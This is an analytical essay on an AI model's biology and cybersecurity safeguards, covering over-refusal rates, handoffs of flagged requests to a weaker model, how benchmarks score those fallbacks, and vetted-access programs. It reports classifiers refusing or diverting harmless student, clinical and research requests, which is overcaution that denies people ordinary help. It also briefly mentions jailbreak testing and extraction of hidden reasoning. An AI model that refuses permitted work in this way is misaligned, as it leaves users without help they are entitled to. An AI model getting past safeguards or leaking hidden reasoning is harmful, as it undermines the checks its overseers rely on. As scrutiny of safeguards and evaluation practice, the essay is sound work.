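The system card gives a much smaller number that seems to measure the same thing. Anthropic tested its models on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects and reported how often each one declined to help, which it calls the over-refusal rate. Through the API, without the standing instructions that the Claude app adds, Fable 5 declined 0.01% of the prompts and Opus 4.8 declined 0.35%. By this measure, Fable 5 looks like one of the least restrictive models Anthropic has made.

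This result and the complaints can both be accurate, because the over-refusal test counts refusals, while users were complaining about being switched to Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching turned on, and defined over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts that "the model declined to engage with". Under that definition, a prompt that a classifier flagged and Opus 4.8 then answered would not count as an over-refusal.

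If fallback had been working for the 120 exam questions, Opus 4.8 would have answered all 43 flagged ones. The over-refusal rate would have been 0%, but 36% of the answers would have come from a model the user hadn't chosen.

Anthropic chose prompts that were sensitive but acceptable, from 16 areas of its usage policy and in seven languages. They are a good test of whether a model is overcautious about difficult subjects, but they aren't a sample of what people ask Fable 5. A low overall rate could also hide a high rate on everyday biology.

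In the Claude app, Fable 5's over-refusal rate rose to 0.49%, the same as Opus 4.8's. The most obvious explanation is the app's standing instructions, which Anthropic had tightened before launch to make Fable 5 more careful about subjects such as drug use and self-harm. So the new biology and cybersecurity classifiers probably contributed little even to this higher rate.

### The 0.05% figure

In June, Developments Today reported that, according to Anthropic, fallback affects about 0.05% of queries. If that figure covered all the classifiers, flags would be very rare. The article treats the complaints as a sign that the system may be catching more requests than Anthropic intended.

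The figure doesn't appear in Anthropic's launch post or in the system card's description of the new safeguards. It is arithmetically possible. If each flagged session had one flag and every session had 100 queries, flagging 0.05% of queries would flag 5% of sessions. Long coding sessions can reach 100 queries, but most chats don't.

More likely, the figure describes only the safeguard for requests about building frontier AI systems. Developments Today's article includes Anthropic's explanation of why a visible safeguard has to catch more requests, and that explanation was about this safeguard. Anthropic's estimate for the secret version was 0.03% of traffic, so 0.05% would be a plausible revised estimate for the visible one. Anthropic had also reported a 0.05% refusal rate in January for a much narrower weapons filter on an older model, so someone could have confused the two systems. Either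 way, the figure shouldn't be used as the rate at which Fable 5 handed biology or cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

### What the false flags cost, and the alternative of waiting

Most students lost little. Opus 4.8 can easily explain mitochondria, and a student using the app got its answer automatically. The loss was larger if the rest of the conversation stayed on Opus without the student noticing, or if the student used a tutoring service whose software had no fallback. Without a fallback, a question about natural selection could produce an error or a blank reply. The tester concluded that Fable 5 was "largely unusable" for tutoring and coursework in these subjects, which was fair for software without fallback but much too strong for the Claude apps.

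Clinicians had more to lose from fallbacks. When Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, it said users should see far fewer fallbacks when interpreting lab results or trying to understand symptoms, and it promised healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks. The launch version had therefore been handing some of these requests to Opus. The weaker model is probably good enough for a routine blood test. But a doctor trying to make sense of a patient's long record and confusing symptoms is doing something closer to the complex work on which Fable 5's lead is largest, and would have had to do it without Fable 5.

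Researchers lost the most, because they were the most likely to need the stronger model on a flagged subject. Some faced two safeguards at once. A team training a model on tumor data could trigger the biology classifier with the data and the AI-development safeguard with the training code, although Anthropic said it intended the second safeguard only for frontier systems. Goldman quoted Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, mocking the restrictions on people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Famulare's case was worse in a different way, because the flags came at the start of sessions and took away Fable 5 for programming as well.

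Anthropic responds that the alternative was a delay of "weeks or months" for everyone. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz makes the same argument from the user's side. Someone who gets Opus for 5% of their work might wish the figure were 1%, but if Anthropic had waited, that person would have had Opus for all of it in the meantime. Mowshowitz had encountered the classifiers only when asking Fable 5 about its own system card, and Opus 4.8 handled those questions well.

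The argument is a convincing reply to people who think Anthropic should have waited. A doctor who got Opus for clinical questions in June was no worse off on those questions than in May, and could use Fable 5 for other things. Subscribers didn't have to pay extra during the launch period, because Anthropic included the model in its paid plans. Those who were worse off were mainly people who lost time to interruptions and unexplained errors. They could have avoided most of that by choosing Opus for biology themselves, but only once they understood what was happening.

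The early release gained less time than the dates suggest, because Fable 5 was withdrawn for part of that period under the export-control order. Excluding the withdrawal, users outside biology got about 39 days of Fable 5 that they would have missed if Anthropic had waited for the August classifier. Biology users were subject to the broad block for the same 39 days. Anthropic couldn't have known about the withdrawal when it made its decision in June, so the lost time doesn't count against its reasoning.

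Besides waiting, Anthropic could have launched with a slightly narrower block. High-school biology would have been the safest subject to exempt, since an explanation of natural selection gives no uplift to anyone. But a classifier needs some way to recognize such questions, and any exception gives attackers something to imitate. If exam questions got through, an attacker could write a question about growing a virus in the style of an exam. The classifier would have to judge the content as well as the style, and training it to do that reliably is the work that Anthropic says took until August.

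That defense is plausible for virology and college chemistry. It is less convincing for questions like "What is protein?", which Fable 5 was answering normally two days after launch. If Anthropic fixed the handling of that question overnight, it could probably have exempted much of basic biology before the release at little risk. But one question isn't enough to know, and Anthropic hasn't described any changes to the biology classifier that week.

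False flags can also affect people who never use Fable 5. David Kasten, head of policy at the nonprofit Palisade Research, told Business Insider that frequent switches to a weaker model could lead the public and policymakers to underestimate what the strongest models can do. A legislator who tried Fable 5 on a biology question in June would have seen Opus 4.8's answer. The label would have shown which model wrote it, but not how much better Fable 5's answer might have been.

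## Scoring a model that another model sometimes replaces

People who benchmark AI models run thousands of questions at once and normally score a model by the share it gets right. When a classifier flags a question and Opus 4.8 answers it in place of Fable 5, they have to decide whether that answer counts toward Fable 5's score.

### Three ways to count a flagged question

An evaluator can count a flagged question as a failure, accept the substitute's answer, or leave the question out. These methods can produce very different scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a September results page from a benchmarking company, gives enough detail about two tests to work out all three scores for that version.

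| Test | Tasks with a fallback | Fallbacks count as failures | Substitute's answers count | Only tasks Fable did alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 79.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 10.7% | 22.9% | 41.8% |

Vals AI published the first two scores. The third, 41.8%, comes from the counts on SRE Bench, where Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone. With a substitute model's help, it passed 32 of the other 195.

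A developer whose software has no fallback needs the first score, because a flagged request gets no answer. So does a company whose rules allow only Fable for a certain job. People who use the Claude apps with the default settings need the second, blended score, since it includes the answers they would get. But a blended score can be a poor measure of Fable itself. A chart in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* puts the fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming test, at 100%, so a blended score on that test would essentially be a score for Opus 4.8.

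The third score is closest to the underlying model's ability, which is what researchers usually want to know. But it covers only the questions that the classifiers didn't flag, and those aren't a random sample. The 67 SRE Bench tasks that Fable 5.1 did alone may have been easier than the rest. To compare that 41.8% with another model's score, an evaluator has to rescore the other model on the same 67 tasks.

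### What evaluators chose in June

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before its release, counted Opus 4.8's fallback answers toward Fable 5's score. Fable 5 ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with a score of 64.9. About 8% of the tasks involved a fallback, mostly on science questions. That is higher than Anthropic's launch figure of 5% of sessions, as one would expect from tests with so much science. On GDPval-AA, a test of ordinary office work, only 2% of tasks involved a fallback.

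Fable 5 would probably have outscored Opus 4.8 even without its help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions as the fallback. If Opus 4.8 got about 45% of those right, roughly its score on the whole test, it contributed about 4 points. Without them, Fable 5 would have scored about 49%.

Vals AI noticed a high rate of refusals through the API, especially on biology and cybersecurity, and then switched fallback on. The tests mainly affected were Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the company also published scores that counted each refusal as a failure. The two methods gave nearly the same score on its overall index, 75.14% and 74.92%.

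On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with fallback, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

The two scores differ only by the questions that a classifier flagged and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Those questions make up 37.6% of the test, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that share. They can't have flagged more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% of the questions correctly by itself. If each model answered the same fraction of its own questions correctly, the classifiers flagged about 40% of the test.

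The same arithmetic shows that Fable 5 was right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. The 55.56% score was low almost entirely because of the classifiers, so a reader who saw only that score might wrongly think the model was poor at science. A biology teacher deciding whether to build a tutoring program without fallback would still need the 55.56% score.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, chose not to score Fable 5 on its verified tests. Those tests use secret questions, and the foundation didn't want to submit them while Anthropic was keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. It offered to publish results if it could run the tests without Anthropic keeping the questions.

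### The numbers from Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, reported separate pass rates for tasks that Fable 5 did alone (22.8%) and tasks that involved Opus 4.8 (17.6%). *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* also gives an overall rate of 22.0% and reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks.

These figures are inconsistent. If *x* is the share of tasks with a fallback, then 22.8(1 − *x*) + 17.6*x* = 22.0, which makes *x* about 15%. Rounding could raise that to 17% at most. If 35% of tasks had involved a fallback, the overall pass rate would have been 21.0%.

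The benchmark's paper, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), confirms the 22.0% figure for a public set of 152 tasks but doesn't break down the results by whether a fallback occurred. The figure must average repeated runs of at least some tasks, because 33 passes out of 152 would be 21.7% and 34 would be 22.4%. The paper mentions that some of its entries include repeats.

The split looks more like the result of a single run. Only one pair of whole-number results adds up to 152 tasks and gives both reported rates: 23 passes on 101 tasks that Fable 5 did alone, and 9 passes on 51 tasks with a fallback. The fallback share would then be 34%, close to the reported 35%, and the overall pass rate for that run would be 21.1%.

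As best I can reconstruct, the 15% comes from mixing a single run with an average over several, and the true share is about a third.

 The article doesn't explain the mismatch, so this remains an inference from rounded numbers.

The split also proves little, because three more passes among the 51 tasks with a fallback would have raised their pass rate above that of the tasks Fable 5 did alone.

### When Fable does part of the work

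Either Fable or Opus answers an exam question, but on a long task Fable may do most of the work before a classifier stops it and Opus takes over. Counting the task as a failure then gives Fable no credit for its work, while accepting the result also credits Fable with whatever Opus did afterwards.

LatchBio, which makes software for analyzing biological data, tested Fable 5.1 on biology tasks and found that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the questions alone which tasks will be flagged, and has to check the logs of each run. LatchBio recommends switching fallback on so that this work isn't lost.

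Switching models partway through a trial may also lower scores by more than the average gap between the models would. In the system card figures that R&D World (2026) reproduced, Fable 5 with fallback scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 3.7 points below Mythos 5. The average gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 would explain a drop of only about one point. The actual drop, spread over the 20.9% of trials that fell back, is roughly 18 points per switched trial.

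The classifiers may have flagged the tasks where Opus 4.8 is furthest behind, or Opus may do worse when it takes over unfinished work. Part of the drop could also be due to chance.

### Why a score needs a date

A model's score can change a lot when Anthropic changes the classifiers, even if the model stays the same. Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks, tested Fable 5 before the June withdrawal and again after it returned in July with an extra cybersecurity classifier. Its score on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering test, fell from about 65.5% to 54.8%.

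Nearly all of that loss came from tasks in diagnosing faults from the records of running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on tasks in connecting software systems fell by only 2 points. This fits Anthropic's warning that the new classifier would flag more routine debugging. Fable 5 still came first, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Its score on Mercor's test of general office work hardly changed.

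Evaluators also change their tests. A week after giving Fable 5 its 64.9, Artificial Analysis revised its index and listed the same model at 60, now labeled "with Opus 4.8 fallback". Agents' Last Exam has since moved to a version with 122 public tasks. The best model in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* passes 45.9% of them, but this isn't comparable with Fable 5's 22.0% from June, which came from an earlier version.

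The substitutes have also improved. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5, the newest permitted substitute, at 63 and Fable 5 at 62, so falling back to Opus 5 doesn't necessarily lower a blended score.

### Recording fallbacks with Inspect

An evaluator can also accidentally count refusals as failures. In a July ranking by the software vendor MemClaw (2026), four of Fable 5's 80 answers came back blank, although the API had reported each request as a success. The judges gave the blanks about 1 out of 10, and Fable 5 came last on factual questions. Without those four answers, it would have ranked first overall.

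Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, has settings meant to prevent this. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a page of its documentation, warns that a refusal typically scores zero and looks the same as a real failure. An evaluator can deal with that in two ways:

- **`fallback_models`** switches on server-side fallback, and Inspect records which model answered.
- **`fail_on_refusal`** turns a refusal into an error that names the model and the category. By default, the first such error stops the whole evaluation, so most people will want to combine it with `--no-fail-on-error`.

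Inspect marks each switch in the transcript and counts the fallbacks for each task. An evaluator can filter the results by that count and calculate the score both ways from one run. The count includes turns that the API sent straight to the substitute because of an earlier flag, which a search for refusals would miss.

The count covers every model call in a task, including calls by the model that grades the answers, so if Fable is also the grader, a flag on the grading can look like a flag on the task. Inspect doesn't record the category when a substitute answers, so an evaluator can't use it to separate biology fallbacks from cybersecurity ones.

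Retries can also affect the result. One of Inspect's built-in agents, `deepagent()`, retries a refused step three times by default, while another, `react()`, doesn't retry. Two evaluators who both count refusals as failures could therefore get different scores from the same model. The fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, and in batch mode, Inspect ignores it and shows a warning.

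### What a score should report

Readers can interpret a Fable score if the evaluator publishes five things with it:

- **The date**, along with the model version, because the classifiers change.
- **The client**, such as Claude Code or the API, because each handles flags differently.
- **The fallback setting**, including the names of the substitutes and the number of retries.
- **The share of tasks flagged**, for each test as well as overall.
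- **The results both ways**, with the substitute's answers counted and with those tasks as failures.

The third kind of score, Fable's score on the tasks it did alone, doesn't need a separate line when each task counts equally. Readers can calculate it by dividing the score that treats fallbacks as failures by the share of tasks without a fallback.

Vals AI's September page comes close to this standard. It names the two substitutes, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and gives several scores both ways, but it reports the number of affected tasks for only two tests. Even on Legal Research Bench, Fable 5.1's score fell from 55.29% to 54.33% when fallbacks were counted as failures. Artificial Analysis reported that month that substitutes had written about 4% of the output tokens on its index. That figure can't be compared with the 8% it reported in June, which was a share of tasks.

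The published ranking of Fable 5.2, the November version, is harder to interpret. Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* (2026) ranked it first on the Vals Index on November 16 with 71.31%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 (70.85%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (70.45%). The page doesn't include how Vals AI counted fallbacks, and its *Methodology* has no general rule for them. In September, counting fallbacks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's index score by 1.02 points. Fable 5.2 would drop to third if it lost as much and the other two models lost nothing.

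## Narrowing the classifiers and admitting vetted users

Since the launch, Anthropic has worked to flag fewer harmless requests by improving its classifiers and by relaxing them for users it has vetted. The biology update of August 7 was the first to narrow a classifier substantially. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply to two programs that give them a less restricted model.

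### The biology update, step by step

Anthropic described several weeks of work, in this order:

1. It rewrote the classifier's constitution (its list of rules) and added detailed exceptions for harmless uses.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. It produced new training data from the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
5. It checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research while allowing more harmless requests.

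Writing the exceptions was probably the hard part. At launch, the classifiers often flagged a question for its subject alone. An exception has to define which questions about a dangerous subject are harmless. For the student's question about snake venom, a rule might allow an explanation of how the toxin lowers blood pressure but not instructions for isolating it. But the scientists who developed captopril had to isolate it, so someone who knows the field has to decide where the exception ends.

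Anthropic moved the classifier's boundary so that it flags less of the safety margin, and says the classifier also got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Anthropic hasn't said how much each change contributed to the result, although only the second avoids increasing the number of dangerous requests that get through.

In August, Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its own testing. In September, it described the same improvement as the safeguards firing 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The August description covers all biology fallbacks, including correct ones and those on more advanced questions. If the September description is the accurate one, a working biologist may have noticed a much smaller change.

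Neither wording covers dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. Suppose the launch classifier flagged 10,000 biology requests, ten of them dangerous, and the new one flags 1,500. Flags fall by 85% whether the new classifier catches all ten dangerous requests or only five. Anthropic's word "generally" allows for some misses, but the company gave no miss rate. No outside group seems to have measured the new classifier, although repeating the June test with 120 exam questions would be cheap.

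### Who benefited

Fallbacks of every kind, not just those related to biology, reportedly fell by about 67% on Claude.ai, 17% in Claude Code and 7% on the API. These numbers are less certain than the 85% figure, which is the only one in the body of Anthropic's August post. If they are right, they give a good idea of which users had been getting flagged and for what.

If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on each product and other fallbacks didn't change, then biology's share of all fallbacks before the update was the percentage fall in total fallbacks divided by 0.85.

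| Product | Reported fall in all fallbacks | Implied biology share before | Implied biology share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| API | 7% | 8% | 1% |

On this estimate, biology caused about four in five fallbacks on Claude.ai. That fits the launch complaints, many of them from people asking ordinary questions about health and science. Most fallbacks in Claude Code had another cause, almost certainly cybersecurity, so the August update did little for programmers. Cybersecurity probably dominated on the API too, though distillation attempts may account for some of the rest. The percentages don't show how often fallbacks happened on each product, so they can't show which users had the worst experience.

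Developers using Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry also had to wait for the new classifier, because Anthropic updated its own apps and developer platform first.

Fable 5 and 5.1 still hand a large fraction of dual-use biology requests to Opus 4.8, including requests about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. Anthropic allows educational biology questions, but a pharmacology student's question can be both educational and about toxicology. Whether Fable answers such a question depends on the scope of the new exceptions, which Anthropic hasn't published.

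### A looser rule for finding software flaws

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic called this a 60% reduction in false positives, but part of the fall came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. If Anthropic meant to block a request in August, flagging it then wasn't a classifier error, even if the new rules allowed the same request in September.

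Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5's previous safeguards, which included the extra classifier added on July 1 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That classifier had increased false flags, so the improvement over the June version may be smaller than 60%.

Fable 5.1 still hands over requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and binary-based vulnerability scanning (looking for flaws in a finished program without its source code). Allowing scans of source code but not of finished programs makes some sense as a way to guess who is asking, because a company checking its own product has the source code, while someone probing another company's product often doesn't. The guess will often be wrong, since anyone can read open-source code and defenders need to check software they have bought.

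Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic had two outside organizations test the new safeguards and also tested them with automated attacks from Gray Swan. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is reassuring about the worst case but does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

Developers still have to plan for refusals. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, AWS warns that refusal rates are "materially higher than on previous Claude models" and recommends that software treat a refusal as a primary response path. AWS gives no figures and doesn't name the earlier models. The warning is consistent with Anthropic's 60% figure if AWS is mainly comparing Fable 5.1 with Opus models, which have narrower safeguards.

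### Checking the user instead of the request

A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that making cybersecurity safeguards both strong and precise enough was "a major challenge". Better classifier training can't solve the whole problem, because a penetration tester and a criminal can send the same request. Knowing who sent it gives Anthropic information that isn't in the conversation.

Anthropic has three programs for this. The table shows how they stood in November, except that the Glasswing priorities date from June.

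| Program | Who qualifies | What they get | How to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organizations that secure critical software and infrastructure | Mythos models for defensive security work | Anthropic chooses whom to add, with priority for infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals and teams with a legitimate defensive purpose | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity blocks | Apply through Anthropic's online portal |
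| Life Sciences Verification Program | Organizations that do legitimate life-science research | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with biology safeguards designed for professional research; other safeguards stay on | Apply through an online form |

Glasswing's first members included large technology companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The article says the organizations added in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

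The Cyber Verification Program is open to security teams that don't run critical infrastructure. Through the summer, it relaxed the safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. In August, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic would soon extend the program to more dual-use work, such as checking whether a reported vulnerability is real, and would add Mythos later.

That expansion came on October 6. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, and a team applies for the one that suits its work. A Japanese news report, 三村's *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (2026), gives their names as Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Every tier includes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, so the tiers presumably differ in what a team may ask the models to do. Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 to the program in November.

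A penetration tester can now apply for access to a model that does the blocked work, instead of rewording requests and hoping that Opus 4.8 will answer. An Anthropic help page that said Opus 5.5 wasn't in the program was out of date after October 6.

Anthropic also shares the strongest model's abilities without giving open-ended access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers on Claude Enterprise plans could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. An attacker could still scan someone else's open-source code, but a product built to find and patch flaws is less useful for an attack than a model that will take any instruction. The same announcement included $35 million in credits for organizations that patch open-source software.

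Biologists had nothing comparable until September, when Anthropic enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The program accepts organizations, so a student working alone probably can't join, even with a harmless project.

### What vetted users gain

The clearest benefit so far is in security. According to 三村's report, Project Glasswing has found more than 129,000 validated vulnerabilities. That figure counts discoveries, which protect nobody until someone fixes the flaws. But defenders can't fix flaws they don't know about, and Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked much of this search.

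In biology, Mythos 5.1 has designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Designing them is an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organizations tested the designs, which covered 12 targets, and nearly half worked. Anthropic puts the typical success rate at 10 to 15%. Fable 5.1 users can't get this help because molecular design is one of the blocked subjects.

Verified users may not need Mythos for most of the gain, however. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the restricted models with Opus 5.5 when its safeguards are off:

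| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (known software flaws) | 89.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Protein binder design in 24 hours | 85.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% |

Opus 5.5 beat September's Mythos 5.1 on all three tests, and on protein design it came within three points of Mythos 5.2. For a biologist, getting past the classifiers seems to matter more than getting the strongest model. Anthropic could therefore admit people in stages, starting with relaxed safeguards on Opus for labs it isn't ready to trust with Mythos.

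### Delay and unequal access

Biologists waited months for the broader trusted access that Anthropic promised at the launch on June 9. In August, Anthropic was still promising a path for researchers. By September 1 it had enrolled a few participants but hadn't opened enrollment to scientists in general. By November 9, five months after the launch, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was inviting organizations to apply and called the program "recently expanded".

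Anthropic's own scientists could use its most capable model for life-science research while the company was still blocking that work for everyone else. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results from a combination of Mythos and Opus models. Publishing them helped other scientists judge what they might gain, but it also showed that the company was already using abilities it withheld from them. Howard had made a similar complaint about AI research in June.

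Access also depends on where an organization is based. The June expansion of Glasswing covered organizations in more than fifteen countries. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. A hospital in Europe therefore had less chance of access than an equally trustworthy one in the United States.

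Testers also lost access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI missed the period when Anthropic could still change the safeguards before release. In June, AISI had needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak for single questions on Fable 5. Limiting access may satisfy the US government, but Anthropic went without one of its most effective testers on a version with newly loosened cybersecurity rules.

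### The risk of a misused account

Vetting an organization doesn't guarantee that everyone who works there is honest, and it doesn't prevent password theft. Suppose 200 verified organizations each give 50 people access, and each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misused in a given year. About ten of the 10,000 accounts would then be misused each year. These numbers are invented, but some misuse is likely in a program that grows to thousands of organizations, even if the vetting is good.

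A thief who takes over one of these accounts doesn't need a jailbreak for the work the account is cleared to do, so Anthropic has to notice the misuse from the pattern of requests. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, which gives it a record to search. But customers in the Cyber Verification Program who already have zero data retention, and meet Anthropic's conditions, can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until a new system is ready. Anthropic has relaxed the classifiers for those customers without storing their conversations.

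The new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is meant to close this gap. It runs automated monitoring on conversations stored in the customer's own cloud, so Anthropic doesn't have to hold them. By default, the customer also does any human review. That should work well against a thief, since the company has a strong reason to catch one, but it would work less well if the person misusing the account also ran the review.

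For cybersecurity, the benefits of vetting probably outweigh this risk, as long as somebody monitors the accounts. Defenders can use the models right away, and an attacker who wants exploits has other tools, even if they are weaker. Biology is harder to judge because a single misused account could do far more damage. Anthropic keeps some protection there by replacing the biology safeguards with ones designed for professional research and leaving the other safeguards on. The amount of protection depends on what the replacement safeguards still block, which Anthropic hasn't described in detail.

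### The same safeguards on Opus and Sonnet

Anthropic has also added classifiers and fallbacks to models below Fable. SecurityWeek reported that Opus 5, released in July, has its own fallback for cybersecurity even though Anthropic avoided training it directly on offensive tasks. Its hacking skills improved anyway as the model got better in general, so it still needed a safeguard.

In the autumn, the help pages gave these rules:

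| Model | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | No fallback |

Opus 5.5 therefore follows much the same rules as Fable, while Opus 5 remains the exception for biology. Anthropic says this is because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to new and dangerous discoveries. Opus 5.5 probably couldn't keep that exception because, without safeguards, it scored higher than Mythos 5.1 at protein design. Exempting it would have given the public an ability that Anthropic was withholding in Fable 5.1.

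Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic's mid-sized line, has cybersecurity safeguards too. Anthropic's October announcement says that Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 all "block most cyber work". The help page for Opus 5.5 makes the safeguards sound milder, saying that they affect only a narrow set of higher-risk requests and that users can still scan source code, sort through security issues and write secure code. Anthropic addressed the announcement to security professionals, whose work is more likely to include exploits and penetration tests, and the help page to everyone else. Programmers should probably rely on the help page for what to expect, and penetration testers on the announcement.

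On the Opus models, Anthropic is also starting to combine the two remedies. It says its work to reduce false flags takes account of "a range of account trust signals", which it doesn't list. If the classifiers use these signals, a long-standing customer might get an answer to a request that would be flagged on a new account. That would help honest users who never apply to a program, but it would make the safeguards harder to measure from outside, because a tester's results would depend partly on the tester's account.

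To prevent distillation, Anthropic has begun to block a method as well as a kind of request. Since September 1, new API accounts using Fable 5.1 can't edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking, which people had done to extract that thinking. Existing accounts were exempt at first, but Anthropic said the rule would apply to everyone on future models. Enforcing this rule doesn't require guessing what a user intends, but it breaks some legitimate software, and Anthropic expected a small number of customers to have to change theirs.

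### What Fable 5.2 blocks

Fable 5.2, released on November 9, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between them.

The biology tests help explain why Anthropic hasn't lifted the block. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, participants used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.

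However, in the same tests, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, the higher of the company's two biology thresholds.

Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but objects to how Anthropic reached it. The scores rise with each model, and Anthropic then decides whether they are high enough to cross the threshold, without having said beforehand what score would. This is a problem because a fixed threshold can't guard against a series of small increases if nobody knows in advance where it is.

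Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how often Fable 5.2's classifiers intervene. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the June launch post, gave a figure of less than 5% of sessions for Fable 5. On the three tests of cybersecurity and protein design, the company lists scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2, presumably because the safeguards would block much of that work.

Scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing, allow a rough estimate of how often the safeguards intervene in other research. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. Opus 5 scored about 29% in September. If each intervention replaced Mythos-level work with Opus 5-level work, the 0.7-point gap would mean that the safeguards intervened on about 1.5% of tasks. The true rate could be much higher, because the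 standard error in September was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, several times the gap.
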